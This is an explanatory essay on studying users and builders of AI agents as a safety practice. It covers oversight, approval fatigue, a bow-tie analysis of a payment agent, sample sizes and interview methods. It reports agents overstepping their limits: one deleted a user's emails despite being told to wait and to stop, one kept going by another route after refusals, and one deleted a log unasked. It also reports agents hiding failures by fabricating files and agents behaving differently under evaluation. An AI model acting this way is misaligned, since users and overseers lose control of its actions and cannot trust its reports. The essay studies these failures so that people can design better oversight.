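# Studying the experience of users and developers when designing AI agents, as a safety practice

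## What this research is and how it bears on safety

An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal that a person has set, for example by running commands, sending messages or spending money. Researchers who study the experience of users and developers look at what people expect of an agent, what they look at while it runs, what they misread, and what they do when something goes wrong. They interview people and watch them work, run surveys and experiments, and read product logs. Companies have long done this kind of research to make software pleasant and quick to use. For agents it also matters for safety, because an agent's mistake often does damage only if the person in charge misses it, and whether that person misses it depends heavily on what the agent's makers show them.

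### The terms

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define an agent as software that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goal by using tools and interacting with its environment. They exclude AI that only completes a line of code as a programmer types. The distinction rests on the harm a mistake can do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an error in a conversation often remains text, while the same error in live software can delete a file or leak a password.

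A user is anyone who delegates work to an agent. The agent's actions also affect other people, such as the recipient of an email it sends, usually without their agreement. "User experience" has a broader meaning than in everyday use. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines it as a person's perceptions and responses that result from using a system or anticipating its use, including beliefs and behaviour as well as feelings. So if a user wrongly believes that an agent will always ask before deleting anything, that is a user experience problem, even if the user is satisfied.

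"Developer" means different things in different papers. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 "developers", meaning programmers who hand work to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. When Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers must build better support for oversight, they mean the people who make the agents, as distinct from "deployers", the organisations that put agents to work. It is clearer to call a programmer with a coding agent a user, and to keep "builder" for the developers, designers and product managers who make or deploy agents for others. One person can be both, but the roles still need separate study, since users can only guess why a prompt appears, and builders who know why may have little idea how it feels to get the fiftieth one.

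Oversight is everything people do to direct, check, stop or correct an agent. The programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits before giving an agent any task, worked out plans with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The most visible form of oversight is the permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most such prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

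Two problems are common when users are asked to approve an agent's actions. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as prompts repeat, until approval becomes a reflex. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both may appear in a log as a quick "yes", but they call for different remedies. Fewer prompts should relieve fatigue, which comes from repetition, but they don't address automation bias, which can affect even the first prompt of the day. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

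### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, after telling an AI agent to wait, Summer Yue lost a large part of her email to it. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can manage a user's mail and calendar. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog, along with a description of the screenshot she posted.

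Yue had told the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03, but the commands kept running. She couldn't stop them from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent. Windows Central reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she killed the processes there, after hundreds of messages had gone.

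Yue said the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. In compaction, agent software condenses the earlier part of a session that has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in at once, then continues from the summary. She said her instruction was lost in the process. This was her own diagnosis, made soon afterwards, and she still wondered whether she had missed a "be proactive" instruction in the agent's files, though she had earlier deleted all she could find. The case shows that this kind of failure can happen to an expert, but it doesn't establish the exact cause or how often such failures happen.

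The incident became a talking point at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's yearly gathering, where the researcher Kate Crawford asked from the main stage how anyone could be sure that such systems had been rigorously tested. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported her remarks and asked whether the user or the developer is responsible when this happens. Testing is a reasonable demand, but a test of the model would have left out much of what is in the sequence of messages.

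### From error to harm

An agent's error turns into harm when nobody stops it in time. For somebody to stop it, a person has to be in a position to do so, and the design has to let that person notice the error, understand what it will do, and act on that understanding. Suppose an agent errs in a fraction *e* of its actions. Let *n* be the chance that the person responsible notices an error, *u* the chance that someone who has noticed it understands it, and *a* the chance that someone who has understood it can still stop or undo it. The share of actions that end in harm is then

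*e* × (1 − *n* × *u* × *a*)

Suppose an agent errs once in 1,000 actions, and its user has *n* = 0.9, *u* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5. The user catches 36% of the errors, so 10,000 actions produce ten errors and about 6.4 harms. Halving the model's error rate reduces the harms to 3.2. Instead, giving the user a stop button that always works (*a* = 1) reduces them to 2.8. These numbers are invented, but whatever the values, a test of the model alone estimates only *e*, not *n*, *u* or *a*.

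In Yue's case, *n* and *u* look fine. She saw within minutes that something was wrong, and by her second message she was telling the agent to stop. The problem was *a*, because her messages in the chat window didn't stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws a related lesson from the same incident, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's condition was in the same text that the software was condensing. Yan calls what followed overreach, meaning an action beyond the task that the user gave.

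Other cases fail at other steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working on people's files and found that the user's review had contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which puts *n* close to zero at the moment of action. Some users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 (the two groups overlap), the prompt didn't help the user judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the whole command carefully and still have a *u* close to zero. The reports all describe things that went wrong, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use. The user's attempt to act can also fail. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*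 had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and could no longer tell whether the refusal still held.

The error rate *e* depends partly on people. Chen and colleagues point out that the same model can behave well in one environment and fail in another, and that a failure a user sees at run time may have begun much earlier, for instance in the permissions somebody granted at set-up. Yue had, in effect, run a test, which passed for weeks because the inbox was too small to trigger the failure. She said she "got overconfident". She had come to trust the product on a small job and then trusted it on a large one, and nothing in the product marked the difference. This is the kind of finding about users that this research collects.

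### Where the ideas come from

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, and a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get that picture. Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She advised, among other things, that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

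Her argument implies that *n* in the formula changes when *e* falls. If halving the errors in the example also makes them rare enough that *n* drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the harms fall from 6.4 to about 4.4, rather than to the 3.2 that a fixed *n* would give. Improving the model still reduces harms here, but nobody can tell by how much from the model's test scores.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies partly on studies of people using chatbots for other tasks, such as writing essays, so the claim about agents is still partly an extrapolation. The settings also differ, since Bainbridge's operator watched a panel on which nothing moved, while the user of a coding agent may be asked a question every minute.

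For that user the closer precedent is research on warnings and consent dialogs, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) brings together. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people attended to or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept a consent dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles boilerplate they already know. This loss of attention, usually called habituation, is not inevitable, since Akhawe and Felt (2013) showed that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds a difficulty specific to agents, which is that an action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email are each harmless alone, but whether they are harmless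 together depends on what the email contains.

This research takes its method from human-centred design, a process set out in ISO 9241-210. Designers start from an explicit understanding of users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, evaluate designs with them, and repeat the process. ISO calls a wrong or incomplete understanding of users' needs one of the major sources of systems failure. ISO also says that the standard does not deal with health or safety in detail, so a team that follows it has to ask separately how the agent could cause harm. Otherwise, the team may build a usable agent with no particular reason to think it is safe.

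Researchers had been proposing rules for designing AI products for over 20 years when *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) drew much of that advice together. The team, led from Microsoft, reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 and had 49 design practitioners try them out on 20 products. Several of the 18 apply to Yue's evening, including making the system easy to dismiss and easy to correct when it is wrong. An early draft also included a guideline on telling the user when to take control. The team found so few uses for it in the products they inspected, such as email filters, navigation and photo organisers, that they merged it into a broader guideline about what a system should do when it is uncertain. Products have changed since then, and when the user should take control is close to being the main question for an agent with access to somebody's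 mail or money.

### What users cannot see

The most serious objection to all this is that a model may have faults no user will ever observe, such as behaving well under scrutiny and badly elsewhere, or making failed work look finished. Mitchell and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. Li and colleagues (2026), also cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. For such faults, *n* is near zero under any interface. On this view, interviews with users are a distraction, and the effort should go into testing what models can do and whether they pursue the goals people give them.

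Much of this is right. Interviews cannot uncover faults that the interviewees never saw, and interviewing more people does not help. A study of 17 programmers, or even 100, also cannot measure how often a model will do something rare and terrible. A laboratory can test a model by creating situations that might provoke hidden behaviour, measure how often that behaviour occurs, and repeat the tests on each new version.

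But those tests miss some problems. Agents are designed to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance, and Mitchell and colleagues add that testing long sequences costs more than most deployers can afford. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that automated safety tests cover only the scenarios written into them, and that agents may behave differently in deployment than in evaluations. Even thorough testing of a model would not show that a user could not use a phone to stop an agent running on a computer in another room.

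Mitchell and colleagues also address a stronger version of the objection, that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this claim depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval assumes the approvals are meaningful. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, and a company treats those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour agents whose work is easy to approve without careful checking. They describe this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it. If it does occur, a model's alignment depends partly on how tired the people who rated it were.

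The finding that people rarely notice a deceptive agent, which the objection relies on, came from studying people using one. Developers and governments still name human oversight as a safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, and asks instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. Testing the model cannot show whether a person at one of those points would catch a bad action, so a developer who relies on that person needs to have watched people try.

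## Deciding what to ask, whom to ask and how many

Researchers cannot watch everything people might do with an agent, so they have to pick the moments when a person's action decides whether an error becomes a harm. In an invented example, a small charity has three paid staff and a volunteer treasurer, who gives an agent access to the charity's mailbox and bank account. The agent reads invoices as they arrive, identifies the supplier, and pays about 40 a month. The treasurer has a day job and deals with the agent mostly from her phone in the evening.

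### One hazard as a bow-tie

The hazard to study first is a payment to the wrong account, since money that has left a bank can be hard to get back. Bow-tie analysis lays out such a hazard on one page. It joins a fault tree, which traces the causes of an event, to an event tree, which traces what may follow (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). Engineers use it for physical systems, and one diagram in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) centres on the loss of control of a dam's spillway gate.

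*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, gives the steps. The analyst puts the unwanted event in the centre and its causes on the left. Between them go the preventive controls, which should stop a cause from producing the event. The consequences go on the right, and between them and the event go the protective controls, which limit the damage once the event has happened. For the charity, the result might look like this:

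| Causes | Preventive controls | Event | Protective controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster writes in a supplier's name with a "new" account number | The agent asks the treasurer to approve any new account number | | The bank holds a first payment to a new account for 24 hours, and the treasurer can cancel it | The charity loses the money |
| The agent misreads a digit on a scanned invoice | The bank compares the payee's name with the account holder's and warns of a mismatch | **Payment to the wrong account** | The agent sends an alert to the treasurer's phone after each payment | The real supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
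| The treasurer writes "pay Morris as usual", and the charity has two suppliers called Morris | The agent lists the day's payments before it makes any | | The agent sends a summary of all payments every Friday | More payments go to the same wrong account |

Any cause on the left can lead to any consequence on the right, so a row has no meaning across the centre column.

All six controls depend on the treasurer. A fuller bow-tie also includes escalation factors, the conditions that could make a control fail. Here they might include a long run of routine prompts before the one that matters, or a treasurer who is on a plane during the 24-hour hold. To find out which of them are real, the researcher turns each control into a question about people:

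- When the agent asks about a new account number, does the treasurer check it against anything other than the email that supplied it?
- What does she take the bank's warning to mean when the name is a partial match?
- Would she spot the wrong Morris in a list of eight payments?
- Does she know that the 24-hour hold exists, and can she cancel a payment from her phone?
- How long does an alert wait when it arrives during her working day?
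- Does she read the Friday summary, and what does she compare it with?

Drawing the diagram keeps a team from treating "a human checks it" as one control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives an example in which the event is the loss of control over a powerful agent, and "human-in-the-loop oversight" is a single item on the right-hand side. For the charity, that item would cover every question in the list.

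According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a bow-tie treats causes as a straight line, leaving out interactions, and often makes explicit what people already know without adding anything new. The diagram can't show how one control may weaken another, as when a treasurer approves more casually because she knows that she can cancel within 24 hours. The review recommends starting with a bow-tie and moving to a heavier method, system-theoretic process analysis, for the complicated parts. In that method, analysts model who controls what and through which feedback, then look for control actions that are missing, badly timed or wrong in context. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) had 35 builders at IBM fill in a bow-tie for a risk in their own products, but builders can only write down causes they have thought of. It makes sense to draw the diagram before the first interview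 and again after the fifth.

### Matching questions to methods

| Type of question | Example from the charity | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why, and how? | How does the treasurer decide that a new account number is genuine? | Interviews and observation | How common her way of deciding is |
| How many people report this? | What share of treasurers say they phone the supplier first? | Survey | Whether they do |
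| How often does it happen? | How many new account numbers do treasurers approve, and how quickly? | Usage records, the logs of what users and agents did | Why they approved, and whether they were right to |
| Does this design work? | Do more people catch a forged number when the prompt shows the old one beside it? | Experiment | Whether they would do the same on an ordinary Tuesday |

Mistakes in choosing a method usually come from using one method to answer a question better suited to another. If an interviewer asks the treasurer how often she approves without looking, she has to remember occasions when she was paying no attention. Usage records would show the four-second approval, but not that she had phoned the supplier that afternoon. Nielsen and Landauer thought that a study based on interaction logs might need more users than one in which people think aloud as they work.

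*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey, built from the interview findings, that collected 115 usable responses. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what their agents do only partly or not at all, while 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. This gap may come from the difference in method, since respondents picked from set answers while interviewees had to explain themselves to someone who could ask a follow-up question. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly. For a safety question, the interviews are the better evidence here, because people who have to explain how something works soon find out what they don't know.

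### Whom to recruit

The bow-tie can also guide recruitment, because different people will defeat different controls. Novices choose the settings that everyone later lives with, often without knowing what they mean. Heavy users have grown tired of prompts and invented workarounds. People without a software background, like the treasurer, may be unable to tell a harmless technical message from an alarming one. Builders know which controls exist, what the agent records and which failures they have already ruled out.

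Researchers need to recruit disabled users deliberately, because a general sample of five or ten people may include none. A treasurer who uses a screen reader may hear several lines of preamble in a prompt before reaching the account number. Someone with dyslexia may find it hard to compare two eight-digit numbers, and someone with a tremor may press "approve" while aiming for "cancel". These are safety findings because in each case a control in the design fails for that person.

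In practice, researchers tend to reach heavy users and their own colleagues. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose experienced programmers who used agents every week, reasoning that whatever troubles them will trouble others more. That is plausible for difficulties everyone shares, such as putting a goal into words, but less so where experts have protections that others lack. The programmers could run tests on the agent's code or compare it with the previous version, while the treasurer has no test suite for an invoice. Even the programmers had trouble judging work outside their own specialities. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and admitted "I'm not a judge of Go".

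Twelve of the 17 people in that study worked at the same company as the researchers. The researchers did not intend this, but developers elsewhere were bound by non-disclosure agreements and hesitated to take part. Most participants therefore had generous usage allowances, and cost barely affected how they supervised an agent. A small charity might turn off a check that costs money. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could often skip watching them run. If a firm studies only its own staff, they may also know what the product is supposed to do and can fill in what a confusing prompt leaves out.

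Relying on volunteers can skew a sample. *Let the Agent Do It?* recruited through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, and cautions that people with strong opinions about permissions may be over-represented. Of its 18 interviewees, 14 used AI tools daily and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. None had more than 15 years' experience, though about a fifth of the survey respondents did. A sample of current users also leaves out people who stopped. A treasurer who went back to making payments by hand after an agent paid the wrong account in its first week will not appear in a study of weekly users, so it is worth looking for people who gave up on agents.

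Covering all these groups needn't take many people, at least for finding problems that the groups share. The usability specialist Nielsen (2000) advised testing three or four people from each group when there are two groups and three from each when there are more, because the observations overlap. On that advice, five groups would need 15 people. The overlap doesn't help with a problem that only one group has, so finding difficulties specific to screen-reader users would depend on three people.

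### How many people reveal a problem

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. Each person in the study has a chance 1 − *p* of not running into it. If the *n* people are independent of one another, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of users affected | 3 people | 5 people | 15 people | 59 people |
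|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 45% |

A study with five people will probably reveal a problem that affects 30% of users and miss one that affects 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer problem at least once, the study needs 59 people.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a curve of this form to data from 11 evaluations, some with users and some with specialists who inspected the interface. On average, one person found 31% of the problems. At that rate, the formula predicts that five people will find about 85%, which is the source of the popular advice that five users are enough. But the rate ranged from 12% to 58%, and at 12% five people find less than half. The lowest rate came from a suite of office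 programs, where 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one person. An agent that can read mail, open files and move money probably resembles the office suite more than it resembles a simple calendar.

How many problems a test finds also depends on which users happen to take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, and others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

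The average is also misleading when some problems are much easier to see than others. If half of a product's problems affect 55% of users and half affect 5%, the average is 30%, and by the formula five people would find 83% of the problems. They would actually find 98% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, or about 60% overall. Nearly all the problems they missed would be rare, and rare problems are not necessarily mild.

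The formula is even harder to apply to agents. According to *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, an article from the usability research firm MeasuringU, the calculation works if the researchers don't change the tasks or the type of user and don't use open-ended, exploratory tasks. But people give agents open-ended tasks, and two treasurers who type the same request may watch the agent do different things. Nielsen and Landauer also noted that for a study to find a problem, a user has to experience it and the researcher has to recognise it. With an agent, the mistake also has to happen during the session. Suppose an agent presents a wrong account number in one session out of 20, and 30% of people approve the number when it does. Then *p* is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, and the researcher needs 199 people for a 95% chance of seeing anyone approve a wrong number.

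A seeded test avoids this by placing a known harmful action, here the wrong account number, among the ordinary ones in every session. This brings *p* back up to 30% and the number of people needed down to nine. The test shows what people do when the agent errs, but not how often it errs. Nine people can show that the failure occurs, but comparing how often two versions of a prompt prevent it takes far more people.

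### What a clean record proves

Suppose the charity's agent makes 300 payments in a trial and all of them reach the right account. The true error rate could still be above zero. To estimate an upper limit, the researcher solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, the error rate at which *n* payments would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, every practising surgeon should know it, because a surgeon can easily take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

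If none of 300 payments is misdirected, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. The charity makes about 480 payments a year, so nearly five a year could still be misdirected. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 payments with no errors.

These figures also assume that the payments are independent, and they often aren't. If ten treasurers each supervise 30 payments, and the risk depends mainly on how each treasurer behaves, then the trial has a sample of ten, not 300. The exact bound for ten is about 26%, so as many as a quarter of treasurers might have a habit that would eventually let a bad payment through. The trial also has to resemble the real job, which Summer Yue's weeks on a small inbox did not.

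The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as if it were the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the charity's old bookkeeper misdirected one payment in 200. If the trustees enter 1% as the agent's error rate, the agent looks twice as bad as the bookkeeper, even though its record shows no errors. Winkler and colleagues say it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommend combining the clean record with whatever else people know about the likely rate.

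### When to stop interviewing

Researchers who interview people to understand how they reason often don't fix the number of interviews in advance. They stop at saturation, the point where further interviews bring nothing new. To judge this, they label passages in each transcript with short codes and watch for new ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, few new codes appeared after the twelfth interview and none in the seventeenth or eighteenth, so the team stopped. Their survey gave some support for that decision. It offered answers drawn from the codes and a space for others, and respondents wrote in only 21 other answers across seven questions. However, people given a list of answers may not bother to add to it.

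Saturation applies only to the kind of person in the sample. Eighteen software practitioners may have nothing more to say about permission prompts, while an interview with the charity's treasurer could still produce a new code. Saturation also depends on the interviewer, since the same questions tend to bring the same answers, and on how broad the codes are. If "checks the request" covers both phoning the supplier and rereading the email, new codes will stop appearing early, and researchers will miss the difference that matters for the hazard.

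A study can reach saturation and still miss rare experiences. By the formula above, 18 interviews have about a 60% chance of including at least one person with an experience that 5% of users share. Saturation is therefore a reasonable sign that a team has heard the common ways of thinking, but it is a poor reason to remove a cause from the bow-tie diagram. One credible account of a misdirected payment is enough to add one.

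### Consent, confidentiality and harmless tests

Researchers handle consent differently. Dhanorkar and colleagues used a consent form and had approval from their organisation's review board. Lee and colleagues took spoken consent at the start of each call, told people they could stop or withdraw, and promised to remove identifying details from the recordings. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that participants gave written consent, although the institution's rules did not require a formal ethics review.

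A study that records an agent at work needs more care than an interview, because the recording may include private details of people who have not consented. If a treasurer takes part, for example, her screen may show a donor's address or a supplier's bank details. The simplest protection is to use invented mail. If the study needs real records, the researcher should remove other people's details before anyone analyses the records.

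A seeded test fails if participants know which payment is forged. The researcher can tell them beforehand that the agent may make mistakes and that some of these are planted, then explain everything afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Some participants will feel foolish for having approved a fraud, and their employers or trustees should never learn who they were.

Confidentiality protects participants but makes research harder to check. The committee that reviewed the IBM study barred the researchers from collecting age or gender, so readers can't tell whether any age group or gender was missing. The *Let the Agent Do It?* team kept its transcripts private, so outsiders can't inspect them. To partly compensate, the team had a researcher from outside the study trace a sample of findings back to the interview excerpts. In a small organisation, leaving out names isn't enough, because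 "the treasurer of a food charity in a coastal town" may describe only one person. The bow-tie diagram needs protection too, because it shows which checks the treasurer skips, which would be useful to a fraudster.

The agent's actions have to be harmless, and instructing the agent won't guarantee that. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. So the test agent should have no access to anything real. For the charity, that means a stand-in for the bank that confirms payments but moves no money, invented suppliers whose email addresses belong to the researchers, and a way for a researcher to stop the agent, which somebody should test before each session. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how Yan went further and had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Any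 such arrangement makes the study less realistic. People may check less carefully when they know that the money isn't theirs, or more carefully because a researcher is watching.

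## Interviewing, observing and surveying people who use agents

If a researcher asks the charity's treasurer whether she checks new account numbers, she will describe what she believes she does. That belief matters because she acts on it, but it may not match what she did last Tuesday. Most of the procedure below is meant to separate what people believe they do from what they do. The researcher screens for people who use agents, asks each of them about one recent occasion, and watches some of them work. The researcher then sorts the transcripts into themes and checks the interpretation with the participants. The survey comes last, so that the researcher can use the interviews to decide which questions to ask and which answers to offer.

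### Screening for real use

People use the word "agent" loosely, so anyone who asks "Do you use AI agents?" will recruit some people who only talk to a chatbot. Dhanorkar and colleagues named examples such as Claude Code in their recruitment material and accepted only people who used agents at least weekly for professional work. They asked applicants to rate their experience in words, because the tools were too new for months of use to mean much. They also used the first few minutes of each interview to screen participants, and excluded one person at that stage.

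Researchers who recruit online need to screen respondents more carefully. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, emailed 4,141 people who had shown interest in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 249 who answered, 104 were adults with at least three years' professional experience who had used an agent. The team discarded five of these because the answers looked machine-written. The survey also left out the exact experience requirement so that respondents couldn't adjust their answers to fit it. Because only 6% responded, all from a group already interested in AI projects, the sample will lean towards enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues accept this bias for questions about how people work with agents, but consider the sample less suitable for questions about how people feel about agents.

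A screening question can also identify people to interview. The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* asked respondents whether they had noticed agents requesting permission before acting, and the eight of 115 who said no skipped the rest of the permission questions. That makes sense for a study of permission decisions, but in a safety study those eight would be good people to interview, since either their agents never ask or they have stopped noticing the prompts.

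### Asking about one occasion

General questions can lead people to recite a policy instead of describing what they did. Huang and colleagues opened their survey with 11 questions about the respondent's most recent task with an agent, including how often the respondent had to change the agent's output. They then asked about the past year in general.

In an interview with the treasurer, the equivalent is "Tell me about the last time the agent asked you about a new account number." The researcher can follow up by asking where she was, what the screen showed, and what would have made her refuse. If the prompt is still on her phone, she can open it and read it aloud. The researcher can then ask what she thinks the agent did after she pressed "approve", and how she knows.

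The order of the questions affects the findings. Dhanorkar and colleagues let interviewees define oversight for themselves, but asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They acknowledge that their four forms of oversight partly follow from that order. Participants separated planning from monitoring without prompting, which gives some support to that particular division.

Interviews also let people tell stories that nobody anticipated. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked interviewees whether an agent had ever behaved unexpectedly with permissions, which brought up the story of the agent that carried on by another route after several refusals. The researchers removed the matching survey question after a pilot with three doctoral students, because a fixed list of answers felt too restrictive. The study therefore describes the problem vividly but doesn't measure how common it is.

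### Watching the work

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *How Developers Use AI Agents*, watched 19 developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real problems. The researchers chose large, active open-source projects managed by their employer, Microsoft. Participants had all worked on the project before, and mostly picked a problem from its public list of bugs and requested features. They thought aloud while remotely controlling a researcher's screen. The researchers told them to concentrate on solving the problem rather than judging the AI, and to keep going, if time allowed, until they would be willing to submit the fix. Excluding four problems that participants abandoned for outside reasons, they were satisfied with the outcome on 16 of 29.

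The recordings show things that people could not have reported in an interview because they never noticed them. One developer, for example, overlooked a documentation link in the middle of a long reply from the agent and searched the web for it.

Another developer was reading a test log when the agent, unasked, ran new tests and deleted the log. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code changes, and ran commands after 10% of those that didn't ask for commands. Some of the unrequested changes were welcome. The study used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, and current agents may differ a good deal.

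The most useful moment for a safety researcher came when a developer saw the agent going down the wrong path but did not stop it. "I am scared it will break something," the developer said, and waited for it to finish. In terms of the earlier formula, the developer had noticed the error, understood it well enough and had a stop button, but stopping seemed more dangerous than letting the agent continue. A log would show an uninterrupted run, which a researcher could easily mistake for approval.

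Participants stopped the agent early after 11% of prompts. They stopped 39% of responses in which it took more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. They solved 83% of problems when they broke them into parts and gave the agent one part at a time, compared with 38% when they pasted in the whole description. Participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Huang and colleagues saw the same caution among the 13 professionals they observed. Two of them had plans of more than 70 steps, and neither let the agent carry out more than six at once.

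Observation also distorts behaviour. In Kumar and colleagues' pilot sessions, some people gave up on the agent and finished by hand, so the team told later participants to try to use the AI for everything. This produced more material to analyse, but it hid users' simplest response to a bad agent, which is to stop using it. Most participants were also new to Cursor.

Huang and colleagues gave participants more freedom, letting them bring their own task and usual tools. Participants worked for 45 minutes and then answered questions for another 30. These sessions look more like ordinary work, but they are hard to compare because each of the 13 participants did a different task. People who could not show their employer's code also had to bring a side project instead.

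### Making sense of the recordings

After coding the passages in a transcript, the researcher groups the codes into themes. Dhanorkar and colleagues began with phrases their participants had used, such as "set deny lists", grouped these under 13 themes, and ended with two broad categories, the forms of oversight and the shortcuts people take. One researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping, so they went back to what participants had said about their motives and decided the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary. Because the paper records this disagreement, a reader who cares mostly about safety can weigh both views and might reach a different conclusion.

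Some teams measure how consistently two people apply the same labels. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Kumar and colleagues report 0.92 for their labels of what developers did and 0.89 for their labels of the conversations with the agent. Both values are very high, but a second author recoded only one session for each set of labels. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are the right ones. Two coders can agree perfectly that a treasurer "checked the request" without either asking what she checked it against. Huang and colleagues did not calculate kappa and instead had their two coders discuss their labels as they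 went.

The researcher then checks the interpretation with the people it describes. Kumar and colleagues sent an early version of their results to all their participants. *Let the Agent Do It?* took a narrower approach, asking people to clarify ambiguous statements and having someone fluent in the original language check every translated quotation. Checks like these catch misreadings of what people meant, but are less reliable for establishing what they did. For example, a treasurer may well object to a finding that she approves payments without looking. She could be right, so the researcher should keep both her account and the recording.

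### How programmers oversee agents

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give the fullest description so far of the work of supervising a coding agent. The left-hand column uses plain versions of their terms, which are a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listed things the agent must never delete; kept a file of standing instructions for the project | Some never touched the default settings; one used an agent that another team had set up |
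| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent; cut the job into small pieces; wrote the crucial lines themselves | It was hard to tell how much detail the agent needed, or to put a goal into words |
| Watching it run | Glanced at the log; paused or stopped the agent | The agent could be confidently wrong about its own reasons; redirecting it often failed, so people started again |
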